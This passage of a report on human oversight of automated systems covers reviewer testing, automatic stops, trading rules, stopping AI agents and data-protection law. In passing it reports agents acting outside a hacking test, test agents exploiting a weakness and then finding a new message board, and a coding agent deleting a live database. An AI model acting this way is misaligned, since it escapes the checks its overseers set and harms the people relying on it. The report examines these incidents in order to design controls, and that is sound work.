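Reviewers also need to be able to use these powers without being punished. Suppose pausing the ordering program for an hour costs $500 in lost sales, while a real fault would cost $20,000 in that hour. By the same reasoning as Chow's rule, the pause is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above $500 / $20,000 = 2.5%. Even if 35 out of 40 pauses are false alarms, the reviewers are making good decisions. A manager who reprimands them for each false alarm will teach them to wait until they are certain, as Knight Capital's staff did. The shop could let any reviewer pause a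 program for an hour without giving a reason, and require a manager's approval to restart it.

Staff also notice what their employer wants. The EDPS describes a study by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from two programs, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. If the shop pays reviewers by the number of cases they close, it can't expect them to spend half an hour protecting a seller. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends dropping such targets and not giving the review to anyone who benefits from approval.

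### Testing the reviewers with planted errors

The shop can measure its catch rate by planting errors in the queue and counting how many the reviewers find. If they catch 70 out of 100, the best estimate is 70%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 60% to 78%. With smaller tests, the interval is much wider:

| Errors caught | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | about 40% to 89% |
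| 70 of 100 | 70% | about 60% to 78% |
| 280 of 400 | 70% | about 65% to 74% |

A shop that plants only ten errors can't tell whether its reviewers miss most errors or very few. If it plants 100, it can use 60% as a cautious figure in its cost test.

Planting too many errors makes the result less realistic, because people find errors more easily when they are common. If 1% of the 400 daily cases are wrong, reviewers normally see four errors a day. Planting two more a day raises the share to about 1.5%, and the shop reaches 100 planted errors after ten working weeks. Planting 20 a day takes only one week but raises the share to almost 6%, so the reviewers may do better in the test than in normal work. The software also has to stop a planted freeze or order from taking effect if somebody approves it.

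Airports already use this method. Software adds images of fictional weapons to X-ray pictures of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she found them. The EDPS says this keeps screeners attentive and helps them learn, but doesn't give figures for the improvement.

Reid and colleagues suggest comparing how many errors reviewers find when they have plenty of time with how many they find under their normal workload. Suppose the shop's reviewers find 90 of 100 planted errors when they have as long as they like, but only 70 on a normal day. Reducing the workload could help them find up to 20 more. The other 10 need a different remedy, such as better information, because reviewers miss them even with unlimited time.

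The shop should also count the correct decisions that its reviewers reject. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects every freeze would get a perfect score for catching wrong ones while letting every thief continue.

Everyday records are cheaper than planted errors, but they are harder to interpret:

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Whether reviewers ever disagree with the program | Whether they were right to disagree |
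| Time per case | A sudden drop in effort, or hard cases that take no longer than easy ones | What the reviewer looked at, or whether she is faster because she has more experience |
| Age of the oldest case in the queue | Whether cases arrive faster than people finish them | Whether people keep the queue short by rushing |
| Planted errors caught | The catch rate for the kinds of error the shop planted | The catch rate for errors that nobody thought of planting |

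An external audit found that Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of Viogén, a program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. The program may have been nearly always right, or the officers may have rarely questioned it, and the 95% figure doesn't show which. An override rate is more informative when combined with a random sample of the program's decisions that has been checked for errors. If the sample shows that a program gets 10% of cases wrong and reviewers override only 5%, they correct at most half of its errors, even if every override is right.

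*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that these measures are a form of workplace surveillance and that people change their behaviour to meet targets. For example, a reviewer who has to spend at least four minutes on each case can leave it open while doing something else. The paper suggests responding to a missed planted error with a break, a change of task or more training, which gives staff less reason to game the test than a penalty would.

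Catching errors is only one part of effective oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish it from taking over when a system fails, and from the more ambitious goal of a person and a system doing better together than either would alone. Planted errors don't measure the other two. To test a takeover, the shop could switch off the ordering program for an afternoon and see whether staff can place the orders themselves. To test joint performance, the shop has to compare the decisions staff and the program make together with the program's own, using cases where the shop later learns the right answer.

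### Keeping reviewers' skills

To keep reviewers in practice, Reid and colleagues recommend reserving a share of decisions for people, which also produces training data for the program. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* likewise suggests regular practice without AI, along with breaks and rotation between tasks.

These measures follow from Bainbridge's argument about losing practice, but the recommendations don't come with trials showing how much practice is enough, so it would be premature to conclude that, say, one day a month keeps a reviewer's skills intact. The shop could have one of two groups of reviewers regularly decide cases by hand, then compare how both groups handle the same planted errors after six months.

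Suppose the shop reserves 5% of its 400 daily cases for reviewers to decide by hand, or two for each of the 10 reviewers. If each case takes 20 minutes instead of six, this adds 20 × 14 = 280 minutes of work a day, or about 4.7 hours. At four hours per person, the shop would need 12 reviewers instead of 10 to keep the load at or below 80%.

It can recover some of this cost by choosing the cases at random from all the program's decisions and hiding the program's answer until the reviewer has finished. The same work then gives her practice, provides part of the random sample, and shows how often she and the program disagree when she hasn't seen its answer. Someone still has to find out which of them was right in those cases.

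Rotation also has a drawback, because a reviewer who has just moved from stock orders to account freezes doesn't yet know what normal payments look like. The shop could move two or three people at a time, so that most of the team always has experience, and use planted errors to check when the newcomers have caught up. The EDPS also reports a proposal by Johann Laux to limit how long people hold oversight roles, but he wants to stop them becoming too close to the organisation they oversee, so an auditor may need to move on even if her skills are still excellent.

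Training is most useful when it includes real failures. Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted after training, while the EDPS cites research in which people who had experienced a system's failures during training showed less of it. Both findings can be true if telling people that a program makes mistakes has less effect than letting them discover that they have just approved one. The shop can use the planted errors its reviewers missed as training material.

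Some automated decisions happen too fast for people to practise making them by hand. The people who watch a program that changes prices every second, for example, need to rehearse on recorded data instead. They can practise recognising that prices have started to fall in a loop, stopping the program and setting safe prices until it works again. The recording can run slowly at first and then at full speed, which will show whether a person could have acted in time.

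## Limits and automatic stops for systems faster than people

If a rehearsal shows that even a well-trained person can't stop a program in time, the online shop has to decide in advance what the program may do and when it must stop.

### The timing condition

A person who watches a program can prevent an unacceptable loss only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the loss becomes unacceptable.

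The time available to stop a faulty program starts running when the fault occurs, even if the alarm comes later. Suppose a fault has cost the shop $100 by 9:00 and the total doubles every minute. The shop can't afford to lose more than $100,000, so it has just under ten minutes to stop the program. An analyst notices the fault at 9:03, understands it by 9:08 and needs another minute to shut the program down. By then the shop has lost $51,200. If a colleague doesn't answer the phone and the shutdown takes three minutes longer, the loss reaches $409,600.

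When losses double like this, having more money to lose adds very little time. A shop that could afford to lose $1 million would have only 3.3 minutes more. Letting the analyst stop the program before she understands the fault helps much more, because she can then stop it at 9:04, when the loss is $1,600.

An automatic stop set at $1,000 would act at about 9:03:19. If it checks the total every second, the loss can exceed the limit by only about 1%. But if losses doubled every second, they would reach $100,000 in ten seconds, and the total could be almost twice the limit by the time a check caught it. An automatic stop therefore has to meet the timing condition too.

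Timing the three parts separately helps show where the delay is. In the AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, staff took three days to notice that agents were acting outside the test and less than an hour to stop them. Better detection could have saved days, while a faster shutdown would have saved less than an hour.

Even when people are too slow to intervene while a program runs, they can still make good decisions about what limits to set beforehand and when to let it start again.

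### What each tool interrupts

| Tool | What it interrupts | In the shop | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on size, rate or spending | The growth of a loss | At most $50,000 of stock orders a week | Many small errors stay below the cap |
| Delay or buffer | The step from a decision to its effect | Orders wait until 5 p.m. | Nobody looks during the delay |
| Staged release | The exposure of every case to a new fault | A new pricing version handles 1% of products first | Some faults appear only at full scale |
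| Separation | The path from one program to another | Pricing and ordering use separate logins and budgets | The programs may still share data |
| Different models | Errors that copies of one model make together | A second supplier's model checks large orders | Different models can make the same error |
| Circuit breaker | A chain or loop, whatever caused it | Pricing stops after a 10% fall in a day | The breaker measures the wrong thing |
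| Stop command for all sub-agents | Work that outlives the agent that started it | One command ends a purchasing agent and its helpers | Actions already taken remain |
| Return to a saved state | Errors stored in data or notes | Last night's price list replaces today's | E-mails and deliveries can't return |

A cap on the rate of decisions limits how fast a loss can grow. Suppose the pricing program can make at most 100 changes a minute, and a wrong change costs at most $5. The shop then loses at most $500 a minute, so the analyst has at least 200 minutes to find and fix the fault before the loss reaches $100,000.

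Staged release limits the damage from faults in a new version. If the new version gets 5% of prices wrong and handles only 100 of the 10,000 products, the shop can expect five wrong prices on the first day instead of 500. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents in an isolated environment, permitting them only a few actions, and adding more agents and actions as evidence builds up that the controls work.

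Using different models does less to stop false claims from spreading than it seems to. Reid and colleagues point out that the AI Village agents that searched for a made-up mailing list already ran on models from several companies. The false claim about the list still spread because the agents trusted a file they all shared.

Saved states are most useful when the damage stays inside the software. Reid and colleagues mention a coding agent from Replit that deleted a live database. A copy from an hour earlier would limit such a loss to an hour's work. But if a fault goes unnoticed for three days, every copy from those days may contain it, so operators have to keep copies for longer than the slowest fault takes to discover.

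### What trading rules require

Share trading has the most developed rules for limits and automatic stops. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. It requires controls that reject orders before they reach the market if they would take a customer or the broker over a pre-set credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others.

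The broker has to keep these financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, so customers can't loosen them. Surveillance staff receive trade reports immediately. The broker reviews the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive certifies that the system complies.

The SEC published its market access rule in November 2010, less than two years before Knight Capital's loss. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but nothing connected the limit to the firm's orders. The rule requires a limit to block orders, so displaying it on a screen is not enough.

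The EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, usually called RTS 6, is more specific about the tools. It is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), and it requires investment firms to have:

- Limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages to an exchange.
- A throttle that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff switches it on again.
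- A kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange.
- Real-time monitoring by the trader in charge and by independent risk staff who don't report to that trader, with alerts within five seconds.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm's kill function can be a combination of switches and procedures rather than a single button, as long as one decision can withdraw all the firm's orders at once. RTS 6 also requires the firm to know which program and which trader sent each order. That lets staff stop one faulty program without stopping the others, provided they can identify it in time.

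Five seconds is fast for an alert, but an automatic stop needs to act sooner. Knight lost about $170,000 a second on average, so a similar fault would cost roughly $850,000 before the alert appeared, and more while people responded. The monitoring is meant to catch problems that the automatic limits miss.

Limits on single orders can miss a fault that sends many small ones. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) therefore calls on firms to check the running total when a program splits a large order. Suppose a customer wants 10,000 shares, the program buys them in lots of 100, and no single order may exceed 1,000. A program that never stops buying will pass the single-order check every time. A check on the total blocks the 101st lot. Knight's faulty function failed in this way because it no longer detected when it had bought enough.

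A companion standard, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), requires exchanges to limit how many orders each member can send per second and to have ways to manage volatility. These controls matter because a firm's own limits protect the market from that firm's faults, but not from many firms selling at once.

### Whether halts calm a market

A halt gives people time to think and place new orders, but the prospect of one can also encourage them to trade sooner. An investor who plans to sell in the afternoon may sell in the morning, while she still can, if she sees the market nearing the level that triggers a halt. If many investors do this, they push the price towards that level. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

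*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with and without a circuit breaker. As prices neared the trigger, volatility rose sharply, trading surged and a halt became more likely. Market data supported these predictions. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), adds that a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of their trading is to share risk and how much is irrational speculation. Presumably a halt does more harm when it traps people who need to reduce a risk.

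Market-wide halts and price limits on individual shares can strengthen each other's pull on prices. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that hit their individual price ceilings during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of the ceiling increased six-fold when the market index came within 3% of the level that would halt the whole market. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* reports that the country's market-wide halts on 4 and 7 January 2016 failed to stabilise the market, added to volatility and delayed the process by which trading settles on a price.

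There is also some evidence that halts help. In the 2010 flash crash, prices steadied after a five-second pause in trading. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the two American regulators judged that the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. That is one case, and the price might have recovered anyway. Halts also happen on the worst days, so comparing those days with ordinary ones reveals little about the halts' effects. Chen and colleagues' model avoids this problem, but its results depend on how well it represents real investors.

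The evidence against halts is mostly about stops that people could see coming and had time to trade ahead of, which suggests changing the design before giving up on stops. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical study, finds that a trigger based on volatility attracts prices less than one based on a price level. The advisory committee preferred price bands to simple pauses. Trading can continue inside the band, and the restriction ends automatically when enough buyers or sellers appear.

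The shop's limit could also have a small magnet effect. If staff know that the ordering program stops at $50,000 a week, they may rush their requests through on Monday and use up the limit sooner. Nobody seems to have measured this outside markets, but the shop could check whether orders speed up as the limit approaches.

### 24 August 2015: when the stops interacted

After the flash crash, American regulators introduced limit up-limit down, a separate trading stop for each security. As Gerig and Murphy (2016) explain in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, each security has a price band around its average price over the last five minutes. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in that security pauses everywhere for at least five minutes. A market-wide circuit breaker also stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index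 falls by 7%.

On the morning of 24 August 2015, share prices dropped steeply. Many of the trading halts that followed were in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Trading paused in 302 of 1,569 ETFs. There were more than 1,000 halts across 327 ETFs and similar products, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. That is an average of at least three each, so many reopened and then halted again.

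An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of its basket, because traders buy the fund when it is cheaper than the basket and sell the shares it holds. Suppose a fund holds ten shares worth $10 each, and three of them stop trading. If each could reopen anywhere between $8 and $10, the basket is worth between $94 and $100. A cautious trader may offer only $93 for the fund. Her low offer helps push the fund towards the edge of its own band, even though the offer and each of the stops were reasonable.

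According to WisdomTree's *ETFs Reflecting on August 24 One Year On*, repeated halts in American shares made it hard to agree on what some funds were worth. WisdomTree sells such funds, so it had an interest in blaming the halts. But Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that the SEC's chair also said some products had traded far below the value of their holdings.

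The pauses were closely linked. Gerig and Murphy found that ETFs in the quarter that normally moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those in the quarter that moved least closely. ETFs with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest. They treat pauses as a sign of sudden price moves, so their study doesn't show how much of the disorder the pauses caused.

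The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger on August 24, 2015. The largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 7.8%, but the index itself showed a fall of only 5.2%. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) attributes the difference to old prices. The index uses prices from the exchange that lists each share, and the New York Stock Exchange opens trading partly by hand on volatile days. By 9:35 it had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. For the rest, the index was still using Friday's closing prices.

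Whether a market-wide halt would have helped or done harm that morning, the breaker failed to do what its designers intended because its input was out of date. The shop's pricing stop could fail the same way if it reads a price list that has stopped updating. The stop would be safer if missing or old data triggered it. The shop should also add its stops to the map of its programs and trigger several at once in a joint simulation, since each stop changes the conditions in which the other programs run.

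### Who sets the threshold

The people who run a program know best what normal activity looks like, but they also lose most when a stop interrupts it. ESMA wants trading, risk management and compliance staff to set limits together, with help from IT. It distinguishes *hard blocks*, which traders can't override, from *soft blocks*, which give a warning at a lower level that traders can dismiss. Traders also must not split an order to get around a hard block.

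Limits tend to rise over time. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, says in its *Market Access Rule* guidance that common failings include setting limits at unreasonable levels and raising them temporarily without proper approval or without restoring the old value afterwards. Small permanent increases also add up. Ten increases of 5% raise a limit by 63%, even if nobody ever approved an increase that large.

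A low threshold causes false alarms, and a high one lets real faults run longer. Suppose the shop has one real pricing fault a year, and each false stop costs it $1,000 in lost sales:

| Stop after a fall of | False stops a year | Cost of false stops | Loss from the real fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| 10% | 6 | $6,000 | $25,000 | $31,000 |
| 20% | 1 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $101,000 |

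These figures are invented, but the cheapest threshold is often somewhere in the middle. A soft block at 5% could improve on it. If a person needs five minutes to check each warning, 40 warnings take less than four hours a year, and she may catch the real fault before it reaches 10%.

The shop will have to guess these numbers at first. ESMA expects firms to count how often each limit triggers and to use the counts when they revise the limit. If a limit triggers every day, it may be too tight or the program may be getting worse, so somebody should look at the cases before raising the limit. One that never triggers might be fine, too loose or broken, and only a test with a deliberately bad order can confirm that it isn't broken.

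### Systems that cannot simply stop

For some systems, stopping is itself dangerous. Imagine four power lines that each carry 100 megawatts and can carry 130. An automatic switch disconnects one of them because of a fault. If the power spreads evenly over the other three, each now carries about 133 megawatts, so their switches disconnect them too, which protects the lines but leaves the town without electricity.

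A ventilator that shuts down when its readings look odd could kill the patient. Such systems need to fall back to a safe state instead of switching off. A drug pump whose dosing program misbehaves could return to the last dose that a doctor approved and sound an alarm. But that dose may be wrong an hour later, so the fallback only gives staff a limited time to take over. The timing condition applies again, with the fallback's safe period on the right-hand side.

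Trading firms have a milder version of the problem. A firm that stops its programs still owns whatever they bought, and if many firms withdraw together, buyers disappear, as they did in the flash crash. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut down a trading system without creating disorderly trading, and to have another way to manage the orders and positions left behind.

Even the shop has to define what "stop" means. If the pricing program halts after a coat's price has fallen from $100 to $90, and the price stays there, the shop may sell the coat at a loss all weekend. Returning to the last price a person approved would be safer. Stopping the ordering program could leave the shelves empty, so the shop might let it repeat last week's order up to a low limit.

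### Stopping AI agents

AI agents can be harder to stop than an ordinary trading program because they can start other agents. If a purchasing agent starts three helpers, each helper starts three more, and each of those does the same, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. Stopping the first agent leaves the other 39 running unless the stop command reaches them too.

Besides the shutdown command and time limits, Reid and colleagues recommend that the platform cap the number of agents, how often they call other software and how much computing they use. With 13 agents already running, a cap of 20 would have let only seven of the 27 fourth-generation agents start.

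Stopping an agent's access is harder if the software checks permission only at the start of a task. An agent that began work at 9:00 may still be spending at 11:00 even though a manager withdrew its budget at 10:00. Reid and colleagues recommend that the software interrupt work in progress when permissions change and check permission again for every sensitive action. They also recommend that an agent give a helper only the permissions the helper needs, which limits what the helper can do before anyone stops it.

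OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for showing that a severe alert was false also has to be short enough to limit the harm. Half an hour would have been fast enough in the attack on Hugging Face, which went on for days, provided the alert came early. It would be far too slow for a shop's agent that can empty an account in a minute, so the shop needs a spending cap.

There is little evidence yet about how well these limits and stops work for agents. Reid and colleagues make recommendations but report no measured effects, and they note that companies rarely publish their failures, especially the ones they contain. The shop can test its own stops by starting 40 harmless agents, stopping the first and counting how many are still running a minute later.

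### Deciding to restart

Some stops can safely end automatically, such as the pause in the flash crash, which didn't have to give anyone time for repairs. But if the stop points to a fault in the organisation's own program, an automatic restart would repeat the fault. That is a good reason for RTS 6 to require a designated person to switch a throttled system back on.

Before restarting a stopped program, the person responsible should be able to answer three questions. What caused the stop, and has anyone fixed it? Which wrong actions are still in effect, including stored notes, logins and orders? Are the programs that depend on this one ready for its output? When OpenAI resumed its tests in July 2026, it had fixed the weakness its agents had used but not what led them to look for one, and the agents soon had a new message board.

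If she can't find the cause, she may still have to restart the program, since the shop can't stay closed for weeks. She can start with lower limits and fewer products, and assign someone to watch the program and stop it again if necessary. Raising the threshold just because it was crossed would be a mistake.

Restarting everything at once can also cause a new failure. The server in the earlier example handles 1,000 requests a second, and each of its 400 programs usually sends two a second. If each program has also saved up five requests during a stop and they all restart together, they send 2,800 requests in the first second and overload the server. If 40 programs restart each second instead, the total never exceeds 1,000 requests a second, and all of them are running again after ten seconds.

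A restart doesn't undo what the program did to other companies. The shop can restore its own price list within minutes, but it can't cancel an order that a supplier has already accepted. Reid and colleagues point out that the shop then depends on the supplier's cooperation, the contract or the law, all of which work much more slowly than the programs.

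## Legal duties and responsibility when several organisations' programs interact

If a supplier refuses to cancel an order that the shop's program placed by mistake, a court may have to decide who pays, though the contract will settle many such disputes. The laws that specifically require human oversight mostly protect one person from one decision or regulate one system at a time, so they fit some of the shop's programs much better than others.

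### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a program makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one example.

An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. It must then offer safeguards that, at a minimum, let the person request human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

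In the online shop, Article 22 probably covers a fully automatic account freeze if the seller is an individual who earns her living from her sales. It would not normally cover the price of a coat or an order for more stock, because neither is a decision about a particular person.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), had to decide how Article 22 applies when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

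The court said Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automatic. The effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. So the score itself counts as a decision when a lender relies heavily on it.

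Otherwise, the CJEU reasoned, there would have been a gap in people's legal protection. SCHUFA would not have had to explain its score, because it would not have counted as making the decision, and the lender could not have explained the score, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

This also helps when many organisations make the same mistake. Suppose 20 banks buy the same score, which wrongly marks an applicant as a bad risk. If only the banks' refusals counted as decisions, she might have to contest all 20. Under the judgment, she can go to the company that produced the score, and a correction there can reach all the banks.

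The judgment gives less guidance when a decision depends on several factors. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, the score effectively determines the outcome. But if the bank refuses only 55 because it also considers income, savings and two other companies' scores, each scoring company can argue that its own score wasn't decisive. The court set no percentage, so such cases remain unsettled.

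### The UK's change of approach

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Mondaq's *UK data reform becomes reality* points out that the permissive approach doesn't extend to decisions involving special category data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

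In the UK, an organisation that automates a significant decision must tell the person affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These safeguards resemble the EU's, but UK organisations no longer need a contract, a law or the person's consent to automate most such decisions.

A reviewer who steps in only on request sees few of the errors. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 1,000 applications and 5% of those applicants complain. Even a perfect reviewer would correct only 50 of the refusals. The people who complain may also be better informed or less busy, so their cases are a poor guide to the program's overall error rate, and the organisation would still need to check a random sample of decisions.

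### What the EU's AI Act requires of an overseer

The GDPR protects the person affected by a decision. The EU's AI Act also regulates the design of the system. Its Article 14 applies to *high-risk* systems, which include many programs used in hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and border control, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

The company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, and a summary in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) list what overseers must be able to do:

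- Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour.
- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly.
- Decide not to use the output, or override it.
- Interrupt the system, for example with a stop button, so that it halts in a safe state.

The organisation using the system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a suspect's face in a crowd, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

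These abilities address several ways oversight fails. For example, a stop button that leaves a drug pump in a dangerous state would not be enough. But the supplier has to provide them only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. An overseer can know about automation bias and still accept wrong recommendations, which is one reason Green wants evidence that oversight works before an agency may rely on it.

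The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave companies more time to meet the original act's main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
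| AI in products that already need safety checks | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a hiring system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The exemption spares companies from recertifying old products but gives them a reason to delay redesigning them.

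The amendment also weakened a training duty. The act originally required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. The requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent is separate.

None of the shop's programs is clearly on the high-risk list. That seems reasonable for the photo tagger. But the pricing program, which has the strongest connections to other companies' programs, is also missing because the list is based on what a system is for, not on how many other systems react to it.

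### What makes human involvement more than a token

Both the GDPR and the UK's act would be easy to avoid if any click by an employee counted as human involvement. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 therefore say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies a program's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated.

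Uber closed several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic, partly because the company had not made clear how qualified the reviewers were.

The UK's act now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using a person's data to predict things such as their reliability or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. These could give companies more certainty, but they could also set the standard so low that a quick glance would pass. On 31 March 2026 the UK's data protection regulator opened a consultation on updated guidance, according to Erskine-Fox.

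Senior titles and expert committees don't by themselves make human involvement meaningful. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes that an external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The EDPS calls involvement "meaningful" when it actually improves decisions, which is a stricter test than whether a reviewer has authority and competence. It stresses that it isn't interpreting the law.

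Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a reviewer's answers affect the decision. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a program could ask a person a long series of pointless questions, then ignore or even reverse the answers. To an outsider, this would look like close involvement. An inspector could check by using the shop's own test and running the same case with different answers.

The records the shop keeps to improve its reviews of account freezes could also serve as legal evidence. If its reviewers approved all 400 freezes proposed last month, the program may have been right, or nobody may have looked. The shop has a much better argument that its reviewers had real influence if it can show that they had six minutes per case, saw the seller's messages and rejected 70 of 100 planted errors.

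### Who takes the blame

When oversight fails, people often blame the overseer. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it.

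One of Elish's examples is the Three Mile Island accident. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators made serious mistakes while working from a misleading display that someone else had designed.

The death caused by Uber's self-driving car in Arizona had a similar outcome. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company wasn't criminally liable. The driver was charged the following year, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, but she hadn't designed the car's late warning or decided that one person should watch a mostly reliable car for hours.

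Chiodo and colleagues sort failures of human oversight into five groups: faults in the machine, the work process, the interface, the overseer, and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws. Only one of the five starts with the overseer, although she is usually the easiest person to identify afterwards. They warn that when she takes the blame, the organisation may keep using a faulty system because it thinks it has dealt with the cause.

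A fairer approach is to match responsibility to control. The shop's reviewer should answer for ignoring a seller's message that was on her screen, but if she had only 30 seconds to review the case because a manager doubled her caseload, the manager should answer for it. The shop can make this possible by recording who set the workload, chose the program's limits and approved its release. Otherwise, the only name on file will be the person who clicked "approve".

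### Robodebt and the removal of human checks

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the government removed much of the checking that had protected people from mistaken debts. The scheme used tax records to find people the welfare agency might have overpaid. The tax office recorded yearly income, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight. When the agency had no better information, it divided the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights.

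Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her $26,000 over the whole year gives $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight she was on benefits, and the agency demands money back.

Staff had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the agency expected recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. This let the agency increase its reviews from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

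In July 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that this use of averaging did not comply with the law. The commission placed much of the responsibility on ministers and senior officials. It recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek a review, that agencies explain in plain language how the automation works, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms.

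Robodebt also shows how correct parts can produce a wrong result. The tax office's yearly figures and the fortnightly figures that people reported could both be right, but the agency combined them in a way that caused errors. An attentive clerk could have spotted the error in a single case by asking for payslips. A clerk who only checked that the program had correctly divided the yearly figure by 26 would have approved the wrong debts.

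The inquiry could trace the scheme to particular decisions because all the agencies belonged to one government, which could be made to hand over its records. Even so, it reported about eight years after the scheme began. When a failure involves several private companies, there may be nobody who has access to all the records or whose decision caused the whole loss.

### Failures that belong to no single operator

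Suppose a software company's scanner reports 4 coats in a shop's warehouse instead of 40. The shop's program orders 3,000 more from a supplier, whose program buys fabric and takes on debt. When the shop cancels the order, the supplier can't repay its bank, and the bank's program lowers the credit limits of similar suppliers. At each company, a person may have checked that the program responded sensibly to the information it received.

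Article 22 of the GDPR hardly applies, because most of these decisions are about companies and goods. The AI Act's oversight duties may not apply either. Contract law can settle who owes money to whom, but only after the event. The suppliers whose credit was cut may also have no contract with the scanner company.

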